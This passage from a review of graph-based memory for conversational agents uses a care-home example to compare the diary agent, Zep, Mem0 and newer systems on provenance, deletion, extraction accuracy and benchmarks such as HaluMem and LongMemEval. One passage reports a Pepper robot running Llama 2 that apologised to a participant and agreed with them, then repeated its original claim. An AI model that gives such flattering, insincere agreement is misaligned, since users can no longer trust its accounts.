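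Vossen and colleagues show a similar change. A patient has a lunch planned for Sunday 21 January 2024, which the agent stores as irrealis. In a later conversation, the patient says the lunch didn't happen, so its polarity changes to denied. The patient also mentions another lunch in the future, which goes on the timeline without a date.

An extraction error needs different treatment. If the program had recorded that Nina denied the lunch altogether, the record would attribute to her something she never said. Adding a new mention in which she affirms the lunch would make it look as though she had changed her mind. The carer should be able to replace the faulty mention, and the system should log that the carer did so.

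Deletion is harder still, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions. Suppose it has combined Nina's café with Carla's Saturday and inferred claim6, that Carla left the house on 7 November. From this it has inferred claim7, that she can walk as far as the corner. On Thursday Nina says that she mixed up two weekends, that they did eat at her mother's, and that she would like the remark about the café removed. Vossen and colleagues give no procedure for this, but their model makes one fairly easy to work out, provided the agent also stores what it inferred from what:

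```
:claim6 prov:wasDerivedFrom :claim4, :claim5 .
:claim7 prov:wasDerivedFrom :claim6 .
```

The agent first removes mentions 5 and 6 with their attributions. Claim4 then has no mentions left, so it goes too. Claim2 stays, because Carla also mentioned it. The agent then looks for everything that depended on claim4, however indirectly:

```
SELECT ?dependent
WHERE { ?dependent prov:wasDerivedFrom+ :claim4 }
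```

The plus sign makes the database follow the links through any number of steps, so the query finds both claim6 and claim7. The agent should not automatically delete either one. If a neighbour has told the agent that she met Carla at the baker's on Saturday, claim6 is still justified and only its derivation needs to change. The links above show that claim6 came from claims 4 and 5, but not whether the agent needed both or either would have been enough. A careful design therefore groups the premises of each inference and removes a conclusion only when no complete group is left.

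Even then, Nina's words may still be stored elsewhere. The diary agent's modules exchange data through an event bus, which stores incoming signals in order, and a program that later reprocessed them could extract the café again. If the agent has already told the physiotherapist that Carla walked to the corner, somebody also has to tell her that the basis for that claim is gone.

### How the diary agent chooses its questions

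Carla brought up the lunch herself, but many patients would say that they hadn't done much. The diary agent therefore uses its graph to identify missing information to ask about. It divides time into three periods: the history before its previous conversation with the patient, the gap between that conversation and the present one, and the future. It asks about the gap first, starting with the events it expected. If Carla had said on Friday that Nina was coming to lunch, the agent would first ask whether Nina came. It then asks about other events, either openly ("How was your weekend?") or based on the patient's habits ("Did you go to the gym?"). Once it has enough information about the gap, it asks about plans.

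Two proportions determine what counts as enough:

density of a period = events recorded / events expected

saturation of an event = properties known / properties expected

Suppose the agent expects four events over Carla's weekend and has a density threshold of 0.5. After she mentions the lunch, the density is only 0.25, so the agent asks what else she did. It also expects six properties for a lunch: the company, the place, the time, the food, how certain Carla is and how she felt. She has supplied five, so the saturation is 0.83. If the saturation threshold is 0.8, the agent asks nothing more about the lunch, but if it is 0.9, the agent asks what she ate. Further thresholds limit how many times it tries a question before giving up.

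The agent's expectations about an event come from the ontology and the patient's past. The ontology can specify, for instance, that a person does the washing, with water and soap, in a bathroom or kitchen. Food can be an "actor" in a lunch, because the Simple Event Model uses the term for anything that takes part in an event. Earlier events suggest more specific questions, such as "Did she stay long again?" or "Did you drink wine?" Once the agent has the facts of an event, it asks for the patient's perspective, such as how the event was and whether the patient is sure. The graph determines what each question is about, and a generative language model words the question using the conversation so far and the relevant part of the graph.

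This is an orderly way to interview someone, but the two proportions are crude. They give every property equal weight, though what a patient with diabetes ate matters far more than who they ate with. The place of Carla's lunch also counts as known, even though she and Nina disagree about it. Vossen and colleagues plan to set priorities using probabilities learned from the patient's history. Their first baseline follows a script and picks the event to ask about at random. They postponed testing it and training it to choose better questions.

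### Graph memories built by language models

Since 2025, developers have built graph memories that leave most of these decisions to a large language model. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service built on Graphiti, an open-source graph engine. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar product both with and without a graph. Mem0 has an open-source and a hosted version.

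Zep stores each message unaltered as an "episode". A language model reads it with the previous four messages, lists the people and things mentioned, and records facts as links between them. Each link has a short relation name, such as WORKS_FOR, and a sentence with the details. Zep also indexes facts and episodes in both directions, so anyone with access can trace a fact to its source message. Zep's *Context Graph overview* warns that tracing a fact identifies its source but doesn't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct.

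The model can invent relation names, so it might record Carla's lunch as HAD_LUNCH_WITH on one day and ATE_WITH on another. These inconsistent names do little harm when the agent is looking for something relevant to say, because both Zep and the graph version of Mem0 search by similarity of meaning as well as by following links. They do more harm when a carer wants a complete list, such as every meal Carla ate with someone last month.

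The 2025 version of Zep's instructions also told the model not to create nodes for actions or dates, and to write only facts that link two distinct nodes. Read literally, these rules allow only one node in "Carla fell on Tuesday", which is Carla, so the fall could at best go into the general summary that Zep keeps about her. According to Zep's *Customizing Graph Structure*, the current default vocabulary includes events, which should make the fall easier to record.

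Developers can also define their own types in Zep and turn on a strict mode that discards anything that doesn't match one of them. This makes Zep's vocabulary almost as fixed as the diary agent's. But if a developer turns on strict mode for a shared graph and turns off the default types without defining others, Zep extracts no entities and reports no error.

### Deciding that two names mean one person

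Suppose Carla's physiotherapist is also called Nina. The graph version of Mem0 compares each new entity with the existing nodes by similarity of meaning, and reuses a node if the two are similar enough. Chhikara and colleagues leave the threshold adjustable, but the similarity between two people with the same name could easily exceed any sensible value. Both Ninas would then share a node, and Carla would appear to have had lunch with her physiotherapist, or to be getting exercises from her daughter.

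Zep uses similarity and a word search only to find possible matches. A language model then compares their names and summaries with the conversation and decides whether any of them is the entity being mentioned. It may therefore tell the two Ninas apart, though its decision is still a guess. Zep's *Deterministic entity dedupe and strict ontology extraction* describes identity properties, which Zep has since introduced. If a developer makes a staff number or patient number the identity property, Zep merges entities with the same number, without relying on similarity. That suits a clinic, where such numbers exist, better than a chat in which Carla just says "Nina".

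Zep lets developers protect a property of a node, such as a legal name, so that later messages cannot replace it. But this setting works only for node properties, and Zep stores its facts on the links between nodes. If a carer corrects a fact about Carla's walking, the setting doesn't prevent a later message from invalidating the corrected fact.

### Overwriting a fact or marking when it ended

In Chhikara and colleagues' description, the version of Mem0 without a graph compares each new fact with the ten most similar memories. A language model then adds the fact, updates a memory, deletes one that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. If Carla moves from Utrecht to Amersfoort, Utrecht may therefore disappear from the record. The graph version keeps the old relation but marks it as invalid. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relays the practical argument that old memories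 are worth keeping because a user may later refer to a former job.

Zep goes further and gives every fact four timestamps. Two record when the fact began and ceased to be true in the world, and two record when the system added it and stopped accepting it. Suppose Carla moved on 1 October and told the agent on 5 October:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Invalidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
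| Carla lives in Utrecht | 2019 | 1 October | 3 August | 5 October |
| Carla lives in Amersfoort | 1 October | still true | 5 October | still accepted |

The carer can now find out where Carla lived in September, and that the agent sent a letter to Utrecht on 3 October because it had not yet been told about the move.

This arrangement handles changes in the world better than it handles corrections of mistakes. Rasmussen and colleagues write that when a new fact contradicts an old one over the same period, Zep ends the old fact at the moment the new one began. Carla's lunch never took place on Sunday 8 November. If the model treats Saturday's lunch as contradicting Sunday's, the rule ends the Sunday lunch on 7 November, the day before it begins. The model might instead take the two for duplicates and merge them. The timestamp for when the system stopped accepting a fact could represent the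 correction properly, but only if the program that reads the graph uses it.

Nina's dispute poses a bigger problem for Zep. Zep gives priority to newer information, so if the model detects a contradiction, Nina's café replaces Carla's home only because Nina spoke a day later. The original messages still show who said what, but the fact has no standard field for a denial or a degree of certainty. Developers can add up to ten fields to a type of link, so they could build something like the diary agent's perspectives. Unlike the diary agent's graph, which records what each person said, Zep's graph by default records what the system currently accepts.

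Deleting a message doesn't undo all of its effects on the graph. According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, the deletion also removes facts and nodes that no other message supports. But Zep doesn't rewrite the names and summaries of nodes shared with other messages, so these may still contain the deleted information. Facts that the message invalidated also stay invalid. For example, if Nina's message about the café invalidated Carla's claim about eating at home, deleting Nina's message removes the café but doesn't restore Carla's claim, so the graph no longer has a current place for the lunch.

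A person who wants something forgotten also has to find it first. Zep's deletion commands require an item's identifier, and *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), which tested Graphiti, found no operation for purging everything that matches a query. The application's developer therefore has to build support for requests such as "Forget everything I said about the café."

### Mem0 drops the labelled graph

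Mem0 has since moved away from the kind of graph that Chhikara and colleagues describe. According to codepointer's *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs*, the open-source version changed in April 2026. Mem0 removed about 4,000 lines of code that connected it to graph databases. It used to call a language model twice, once to extract facts and once to decide what to do with the existing ones. It now makes a single call and adds new facts without changing or removing old ones. Mem0 relies on search to put the most relevant and current information first, and reports that the new version is faster and scores better on benchmarks.

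The hosted version still has a feature called graph memory, but Mem0's *Graph Memory* describes a much simpler structure. People, places and things are nodes, and two memories are linked if they mention the same one. The links have no labels, so the graph shows that two memories both concern Nina, but the system has to read the text to find that she is Carla's daughter. The system uses the graph to rank search results, and only customers on the more expensive plans can view it.

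| | Diary agent | Zep | Mem0 with graph, 2025 | Mem0 hosted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation names | Fixed by the designers | Free unless developers restrict them | Free | None |
| Merging of entities | Method left open | Similarity search, then a model decides; or matching identity values | Similarity above a threshold | Similarity |
| A new fact contradicts an old one | Keeps both, with each speaker's latest view | Marks the old one as ended | Marks the old one as invalid | Keeps both and ranks them at search |
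| Degree of certainty | Stored for every mention | Only if developers add a field | No standard field | No standard field |

An agent may need only the simpler design for retrieval. But Carla's carer still has to work out which lunch date replaced which, as with a transcript.

Other developers are going in the opposite direction. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory that stops when a new entry contradicts an old one and lets the agent replace the old entry, keep it, or store both and flag them for a person to review. The last option would preserve both Carla's and Nina's accounts of where they ate. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several systems that try to track which stored facts are still valid. StateMem records which facts have replaced others and how facts depend on one another. CUPMem, when it writes a change to memory, looks for other entries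 the change affects. An agent would need something like this to notice that, without the café, it no longer has any reason to think Carla can walk to the corner.

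## Prototype agents and the accuracy of their records

Researchers have built working agents that keep a graph while they talk to people. Leolani, an agent from VU Amsterdam, starts with a graph that contains general categories, such as people and places, but nothing about any individual. Whenever someone tells Leolani something, it adds the claim to the graph and runs hand-written queries for conflicts, gaps, uncertainty and new information. It then turns one of the results into a question or remark. If someone says "I like reading", Leolani replies that it has never heard of reading and asks whether this is something people do.

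### Scoring a conversation by its graph

Common automatic scores compare an agent's reply with a reference reply, which penalises good but unexpected replies. Báez Santamaría and colleagues reasoned that a good conversation should produce a rich graph, and in 2022 they tested this with Leolani. They explained to three groups of students which kinds of sentence the agent could process, and each group then had two conversations with it. The six conversations lasted 45 to 83 turns. For comparison, the researchers had the chatbot Blenderbot talk to Leolani and to Eliza, a simple chat program from 1966. They also made a graph from the dialogue between Monica and Chandler in the sitcom *Friends*.

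The evaluation began with 62 measures of a graph. Of these, 15 treat the graph as a mathematical object, 27 concern its vocabulary and structure as a store of triples, and 20 concern claims, sources and perspectives. Many overlapped, so only 24 were kept. Students also rated Leolani's responses turn by turn on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall rating averaged 2.73, slightly below the midpoint. Leolani scored highest for being understandable (3.41) and lowest for being interesting (2.28).

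The two measures that tracked these ratings best were average degree, which is the mean number of links per node, and sparseness, which reflects how well connected the whole graph is. Sparseness had a correlation of 0.19 with the overall rating and average degree 0.12, compared with 0.09 for USR, an existing automatic score that uses a language model. At least one of the two did better than USR on six of the nine ratings, but neither had a correlation as high as 0.2 with any rating. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings, so neither measure predicts well whether somebody liked a reply.

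The graphs were better at revealing repetition. When Blenderbot kept telling Leolani "I have a dog", the number of mentions per claim rose steeply. Comparisons between types of conversation are less reliable, because the 2022 evaluation used a different extraction set-up for each type, and the one for *Friends* could not record perspectives at all. Báez Santamaría (2024), in *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn*, argues that extraction errors hardly affect such comparisons because the same program makes the same errors in every graph, but that argument depends on using the same set-up throughout.

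None of these measures tests whether the graph is correct, and the published list of things in the students' graphs gives some reason for doubt. The list includes "amsterdam" and "sushi", but also "great-that-i", "my", "None" and "object". The last apparently appears because Leolani asked one student "Has thomas own object?" and the student answered "I own object". The six conversations produced 81,631 triples but only 119 claims. Much of the rest presumably records sources, times and vocabulary, so a carer would need a program to pick out the claims before she could read them.

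### Learning which questions to ask

Leolani's queries usually return many things it could say next. In *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*, Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen (2024) trained an agent to choose among them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The reward was the relative change in some measure of the graph after the user's reply, so the agent did not have to ask whether the user was satisfied. The researchers trained eight versions, each with a different measure, such as the number of triples or the proportion of claims in conflict. On each turn the agent chose from eight types of move, such as asking for a missing detail, pointing out a conflict or commenting on how far it trusted the user.

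Five versions settled into stable behaviour within eight short conversations. The version with total triples as its goal asked many questions, such as "Who has red hair then?" The one with average degree as its goal tended to repeat known facts, wait for the user's opinion and then judge the user ("I do not trust you"). The three versions that failed to settle had goals meant to represent completeness, diversity and correctness. Of these qualities, an accurate record most needs completeness and correctness.

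It is also unclear how well the five stable versions achieved their goals. In a test conversation, none of them ended with the highest value on its own measure, and the version meant to raise average degree had the lowest average degree. However, the differences were small, and the test lasted only ten turns.

The users in this experiment were databases of facts about Harry Potter characters, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The agent and users exchanged triples directly, without using English. This is a sensible way to study the choice of question separately, but it leaves out the extraction of triples from language, where many errors enter a record. Báez Santamaría acknowledges that the quality of extraction affects how well an agent can reason over its graph.

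### A robot's memory of an office tour

In *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction*, Walker, Ultes and Lison (2023) tested a graph memory with 20 participants, most of them IT students and researchers. Each participant pushed Pepper, a humanoid robot, around an office for 5 to 20 minutes and told it the name of each room. The robot took a picture about every 1.5 seconds. A vision model detected objects in the pictures and added them to the graph, each with a probability. The graph also stored the robot's movements, the times and everything said in the conversation.

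After the tour, participants questioned three versions of the robot, in random order, about what it had seen. One version gave GPT-4 the graph as a list of triples. Another gave GPT-4 the same graph as a plain-English description, for instance that Pepper had seen a table in the corridor and "may have also seen" a plant. The third gave this kind of description to Llama 2, a smaller model. Participants rated how often the answers were factual, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). GPT-4 averaged 4.06 with the description and 3.44 with the triples, and Llama 2 averaged 3.68. The difference between the two GPT-4 versions was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03) but not after (p = 0.1).

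The transcripts are more convincing evidence of the difference than the ratings. When given triples, GPT-4 often replied that it could not tell which room came next, although the times were in the list. When given the description, it used words such as "may" and "might" 40 times, compared with 6 times with the triples, and Walker and colleagues found no "may" that the graph did not justify. The graph contained the same probabilities in both cases, but the robot mostly conveyed its uncertainty only when a program had already put it into words.

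All three versions used a graph, so we cannot tell from the study whether a graph works better than a simple log. Most of the factual errors concerned objects that the vision model had missed, which no rewording of the graph could have restored. Participants' objections did not always help either. When the robot running Llama 2 said it had seen no plants, one participant replied "that's not true". The robot apologised, agreed with the participant and then said again that it had seen no plants.

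These prototypes show that an agent can feasibly build a graph during a conversation, search it for gaps and conflicts, and use it to answer questions. But they can't show how the design would work for someone like Carla, because the users were students, researchers or databases, the conversations lasted minutes instead of months, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to inspect an entry, correct it and see whether the correction lasted. The evaluations also provide little evidence about whether the agents accurately stored what people had told them.

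### How accurately programs extract triples

Vossen and colleagues measured this in December 2024. They wrote 331 short statements and questions, each with the triple a program should extract from it, and compared five approaches. The first was a hand-written grammar with 12 rules. The second used spaCy, a general program for analysing sentence structure, and the third was Stanford's OpenIE, which learned to extract triples from Wikipedia. The fourth used two small language models, mBERT and ALBERT, which they trained on annotated dialogue. The fifth was Llama 3.2, a general language model given only instructions and a few examples.

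The main test contained 88 statements:

| Program | Complete triple correct | Individual elements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 51.14% | 67.05% |
| mBERT | 45.45% | 69.32% |
| ALBERT | 27.27% | 47.73% |
| Llama 3.2 | 12.50% | 34.47% |
| spaCy | 11.36% | 34.85% |
| Stanford OpenIE | 0.00% | 27.65% |

The best program therefore got about half of these simple sentences entirely right. The scores for elements are higher because they count each subject, relation and object separately, but a triple with one wrong element can be worse than no triple. If Carla says that she needs her stick and the program stores "Carla, lost, stick", two of the three elements are correct, but the triple misstates what she said.

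Results also varied widely by topic. The grammar got all 13 statements about locations right, but no program extracted a complete triple from any of the 34 statements about family and friends. Strict scoring may explain some of these failures. For "my best friend is he", the expected relation was "best-friend-is", and a program could easily word the same relation differently. The failures still matter for an agent in somebody's home, because people will tell it a lot about their family and friends.

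Vossen and colleagues treat the top-ranked grammar's score as an upper limit because they had adjusted the grammar to this particular test. Llama 3.2, which ranked last, probably did worse than it could have because they did not try to improve its instructions.

### Why conversation is harder than single sentences

For a more realistic test, Vossen and colleagues marked the triples by hand in roughly a thousand fragments of written dialogue, each three turns long. The fragments came from crowd workers chatting in assigned roles, websites for English learners, and a collection of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. They set aside 179 for testing. They had designed only mBERT and ALBERT to work across turns, and report the results for mBERT, the better of the two. It got 3.29% of complete triples and 37.36% of individual elements right. Subjects were easiest, at 68%, because they are often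 just "I" or "you", followed by objects at 26% and relations at 18%.

Ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can supply, causes some of the errors. If the agent asks Carla whether she used her stick on the stairs and she answers, "No, Nina held my arm," the program should record that Carla denies having used the stick on the stairs. The words "stick" and "stairs" occur only in the agent's question, so the program has to combine the content of the question with the denial in Carla's answer. If it processes only Carla's turn, it misses the claim, and if it attributes each claim to whoever spoke the words, it records the agent as the source. On fragments with such shortened answers, mBERT got 1.98% of triples right.

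Confirmation requires the same combination, with the further problem that people also say "yeah" just to show that they are listening. A program that takes every "yeah" for agreement will add claims to the record that nobody made. For coreference, the program has to find what a word such as "it" refers to in an earlier turn. mBERT did worst on this category, at 1.28%.

Negation is risky to get wrong because a small mistake reverses the meaning. An explicit "not" is fairly easy to find, but people often deny things indirectly. In one of Vossen and colleagues' examples, a person who is asked about watching a new drama that evening replies that they have no time to start a new series. Although the person says neither directly, the triple should record that they won't watch the drama, with a certainty of 0.8, and that they feel positive about it, since they would presumably like to watch it.

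These difficulties can't explain the whole result, because mBERT got only 2.20% of triples right even on the fragments classed as ordinary statements. Part of the cause is probably that it lists all possible subjects, relations and objects in the three turns and ranks every combination. If it finds five of each, it has to rank 125 triples, most of them nonsense.

Larger models are better at some of this. In *Open Knowledge Extraction from Dialogue Using In-Context Learning*, Rook gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a graph from a recorded meeting about software for browsing data. The model handled coreference well, and most of its triples were accurate. But the graph didn't show which participant wanted to store what in the database, or whether "search uses data" described the existing software or a suggestion for later. This is only one example with a simple prompt, and a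 prompt that asked for speakers and attitudes might have recovered both. Still, it suggests that a stronger model can produce a largely correct graph that lacks the speakers' perspectives.

### What memory systems miss

After extracting facts from a conversation, an agent also has to update its record when those facts change. The HaluMem benchmark tests both. It consists of long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years. Chen and colleagues first generated about 15,000 facts about these users and then had a language model write conversations that express them. Human annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of what they rated to be correct.

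The conversations also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false that the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant refers to a user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies by naming Linda and Joseph, and the memory system stores Mark.

Three of the scores are simple proportions:

recall = facts correctly stored / facts that should be stored

accuracy = correct entries / all entries stored

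update accuracy = correct updates / updates that should be made

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six versions of commercial and open-source systems, including Mem0 and Zep. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge what counted as correct. On the shorter set of conversations, Mem0 stored 43% of the facts and made 25.5% of the updates correctly. Zep made 47% of the updates correctly, but the share of facts it stored is unknown because it has no function that lists what it took from a given session. The best system, MemOS, stored 74% of the facts and made 62% of the updates correctly. Several of the benchmark's creators work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS.

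Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, and no system changed an entry to something false in more than 2% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to earlier failures to store the original facts. If the agent never stored Carla's remark on Monday that she walks without a stick, it has no entry to change when she corrects herself on Wednesday. The low rate of false updates is therefore less reassuring, because few facts reached the update step.

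On the longer set, which adds a large amount of irrelevant dialogue to the same conversations, Mem0's recall fell from 43% to 3%. MemOS instead stored more, with a recall of 82%, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 44%. It accumulated 99,462 entries, or almost 5,000 per user. Somebody checking such a record would have to read thousands of entries, many of them wrong, and would still not see the facts the system had missed.

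### Results from 2026

Newer systems do considerably better on some of these scores. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model trained specifically to manage memories. Before storing anything, the model checks whether the information is complete, unambiguous and worth keeping. It can then save it, hold it back until the user says more, search older entries to find out what a word refers to, or ignore it. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a graph memory that uses the larger model Qwen3.5-plus and checks new information against related entries before saving it. The table compares both with the 2025 results on the shorter set.

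| System | Recall | Accuracy | Updates correct | False suggestions ignored | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 57% | 53% |
| Zep, 2025 | unknown | unknown | 47% | unknown | 55% |
| MemOS, 2025 | 74% | 60% | 62% | 45% | 67% |
| MemReader, April 2026 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 19% | 57% |
| MOSAIC, July 2026 | 84% | 72% | 56% | 70% | 73% |

MemReader nearly solves extraction and updating as HaluMem measures them. However, it ignored only 19% of the false suggestions, so it usually saved what the assistant had said even though the user never confirmed it. Kang and colleagues label lower scores as better in this column, but HaluMem defines higher scores as better. For Carla, this weakness could matter more than a few missing facts. If the assistant wrongly remarks that Nina is a nurse and Carla doesn't correct it, the physiotherapist may later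 conclude from the record that there is a nurse in the family.

MemReader's excellent record also didn't lead to better answers, since MemOS answered more questions correctly with a worse record. Part of the reason may be that the 2025 figures come from tests with GPT-4o, while Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge the answers. They suggest that the answers also depend on retrieval and the answering model. MemReader and the benchmark both come from MemTensor, so a test by an outside group would be welcome.

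MOSAIC is more balanced, but it still misses more than 40% of updates on the shorter set. On the longer set, Zhao and colleagues report that it made 83% of updates correctly, with an accuracy of 37%. These figures are hard to interpret because they combine results from two runs. The system also stored only 4,163 entries that matched the benchmark's facts, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 91% on about 15,000 facts unless many entries covered several facts or the run covered only part of the benchmark.

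Other results from 2026 vary just as widely. The system in *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) had 81% recall and 95% accuracy, while the one in *TRUSTMEM* (2026) stored 57% of the facts and made 47% of the updates correctly. All these results date from July 2026 or earlier, and systems built on newer models may do better. A well-trained system can capture nearly everything in a simulated conversation, but no system in these comparisons does this and also reliably resists false suggestions.

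Zhao and colleagues also tested whether memory systems detect contradictions. They planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure, for example by changing a target of below 130/80 to below 160/100. MOSAIC detected 33 of the errors, and none of the six other systems detected more than 7. The comparison favours MOSAIC somewhat, because the other systems ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

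MOSAIC compares a new entry only with its closest neighbours in the graph, and about 60% of the contradictions it missed were between entries that lay far apart. In Carla's case, it might detect that "walks without a stick" conflicts with "needs a stick", but not that "needs a stick" conflicts with a remark about carrying two shopping bags home.

### When people disagree about what was said

All of these tests depend on having a correct record to compare with. Kniele, Donatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Co-Construction of Episodic Memories*, report a small pilot that casts doubt on whether there is one. They imagine a person and an agent who witness the same events, tell each other what they remember and combine their accounts. To combine them, the agent has to decide which parts overlap, which add information and which conflict.

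The researchers used five wordless comic strips as a stand-in for shared experiences. A person had described each strip, and the language model Gemini described it too. Gemini then compared the two descriptions and sorted the information as overlapping, complementary or conflicting. The researchers repeated this with one panel missing from each strip, which made ten samples. Four annotators worked in pairs, two to a sample, and marked the errors they found in Gemini's sorting.

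The annotators rarely marked the same errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.18, even though two marked passages counted as a match if they shared a single word. The researchers then asked one annotator to review a partner's annotations and add any that seemed right, which raised the agreement to 0.38. Some of the disagreement therefore came from annotators missing errors, and most of the rest seems to have come from different views of what the descriptions implied.

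One strip shows two spies having tea. The person wrote that both spies quickly leave the table, and Gemini described the tea service as abandoned. Gemini treated these as separate pieces of information. An annotator thought they overlapped, because an abandoned tea service implies that the spies have left, and spies who leave are unlikely to take the tea service with them. Elsewhere, the spies walk to the table shoulder to shoulder in one description and grapple and wrestle their way there in the other. Both annotators called this a conflict, but Kniele and colleagues point out that the spies could have been doing both.

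This is a very small study of comic strips, and its annotators were judging how a model sorted two texts, not recording a conversation. People can agree much better on what someone has explicitly said. In a pilot, Vossen and colleagues marked complete triples in their dialogue fragments with an agreement of 0.77, on a similar but not identical measure. But they were experts marking particular words in the text, and agreement is likely to drop once a record includes what somebody meant or implied.

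Suppose Carla says, "I managed the stairs, with Nina right behind me," and the program stores that she climbed the stairs unaided. Carla may think this is accurate, since Nina never touched her, while Nina may think it is badly wrong, since she was there to catch her mother. If they disagree, the carer can't correct the entry as she would a wrong date, because there is no agreed right answer. HaluMem avoids this problem because its facts were written before its conversations, so each conversation comes with a list of what it is supposed to mean, which real conversations lack.

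Kniele and colleagues propose that the agent should ask people what they think is implied and whether two accounts really conflict, but their pilot included no conversation in which an agent could try this.

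## Benchmarks comparing explicit memory with searching the transcript

A record with gaps and errors may still be worth keeping if it helps an agent answer questions. An alternative is to keep only the transcript and search it for each question. Researchers compare the two by giving an agent a long conversation history, asking questions about it and counting the correct answers.

### The questions and how judges score them

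*LongMemEval* (2024) tests five abilities: extracting information, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with facts that change, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer. One version, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, each with its own history. In an invented example of a changed fact, Carla tells the assistant early in the history that she walks around the house without her stick, and many sessions later she mentions that she now needs it. The question is then, "Do I use my stick indoors?" A language model marks the answer right or wrong.

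BEAM, from 2026, tests a wider range of skills, including summarizing, ordering events, handling contradictions, and continuing to follow an earlier instruction. BEAM-100K has 20 conversations with 20 questions each, and most questions allow partial credit. In another invented example, Carla asks, "How has my walking changed since the fall?" The marking scheme lists three points: she walked unaided at first, she now uses a stick, and the change came at the weekend. The judge gives each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the scores, so an answer with two points right and one half right scores 0.83.

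### Six memory systems against the transcript

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six explicit memory systems with raw-history retrieval on both benchmarks. It treats construction, which turns the history into a store, separately from retrieval and answering. For raw-history retrieval, construction only involves splitting the transcript into turns and indexing them, without calling a large language model.

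The six systems store conversations in quite different ways. MemoryBank keeps pairs of turns and adds a summary of each session. A-Mem writes a note for every turn and links similar notes. Mem0 (in a version without a graph) and LightMem extract short facts. SimpleMem also extracts facts and uses a language model to plan each search. HyperMem groups facts into episodes and topics.

Zhou and colleagues used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to build all the stores and write the answers, which GPT-4o mini then judged. They also fixed BEAM's judging program, which had not shown the judge the question. In the first round, each memory system used its own search method. For the transcript, they tried two embedding models, which produce the numbers used in a similarity search: the weaker MiniLM and the stronger Qwen3-Embedding.

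| What the agent used | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, all turns, Qwen3-Embedding | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Transcript, all turns, MiniLM | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Transcript, user's turns only, MiniLM | 65.6% | 54.8% |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% |
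| Whole history, no search | 22.2% | 24.4% |

On LongMemEval-S, the best memory system scored 64.0% and the best transcript search 78.0%. On BEAM-100K the gap was much smaller, at 53.9% against 56.2%.

The 14-point gap overstates the case against explicit memory, because most of it comes from a better embedding model. LightMem searches its facts with MiniLM, and the best transcript search using MiniLM scores 65.6%, only 1.6 points more than LightMem. The result still weakens the case for memory systems, since a developer can swap the embedding model in an afternoon and has no store to build or maintain.

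The poor result for the whole history applies only narrowly, because Zhou and colleagues cut each history to its most recent 100,000 tokens and gave it to a model that is small by current standards. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better. But for a model of this size, selecting a few relevant passages clearly helps.

### Giving every system the same search

To evaluate the stores themselves, Zhou and colleagues kept each one fixed and varied the search. They tested every combination of eight search methods and eight limits on how much the model could read, for a total of 64 per system. Four limits were set in items (3, 5, 10 or 20) and four in tokens (200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000). Ten session summaries contain far more text than ten one-line facts, so an item limit lets some systems supply more text than others. Some memory systems did well under item limits but often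 lost ground under token limits, when every system could supply the same amount of text.

Transcript search remained strongest overall on both benchmarks. The next table compares the best of three transcript searches with the best of the six memory systems on each type of question, for one setting (Qwen3-Embedding with 1,000 tokens).

| Type of question | Benchmark | Best transcript search | Best memory system |
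|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | LongMemEval-S | 88.9% | 79.2% |
| Changed facts | BEAM-100K | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| Several sessions | LongMemEval-S | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| Several sessions | BEAM-100K | 65.5% | 55.4% |
| Abstaining | LongMemEval-S | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Abstaining | BEAM-100K | 61.2% | 76.2% |
| Contradictions | BEAM-100K | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Order of events | BEAM-100K | 36.0% | 37.0% |

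The results for changed facts are the most surprising, since memory systems are meant in large part to keep up with change. One likely reason is that every passage reached the model with the date of its session. If a search returns both of Carla's remarks about her stick, the model only has to identify the later one. A memory system has to make the update correctly when it writes the entry, and the HaluMem results showed that many systems fail to do this.

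Explicit memory has its clearest advantage in abstaining from questions the conversation doesn't answer. This matters in care, because an agent that invents a blood-pressure reading is worse than one that admits it has none. However, the lead on LongMemEval-S is two questions out of 30. The lead on BEAM-100K is equivalent to six questions out of 40, but HyperMem, the system that achieved it, otherwise did poorly on that benchmark. A system can be good at abstaining simply because it has stored or retrieved little that could mislead the model. When Zhou and colleagues later gave the model no passages for these unanswerable questions, every system scored 100%.

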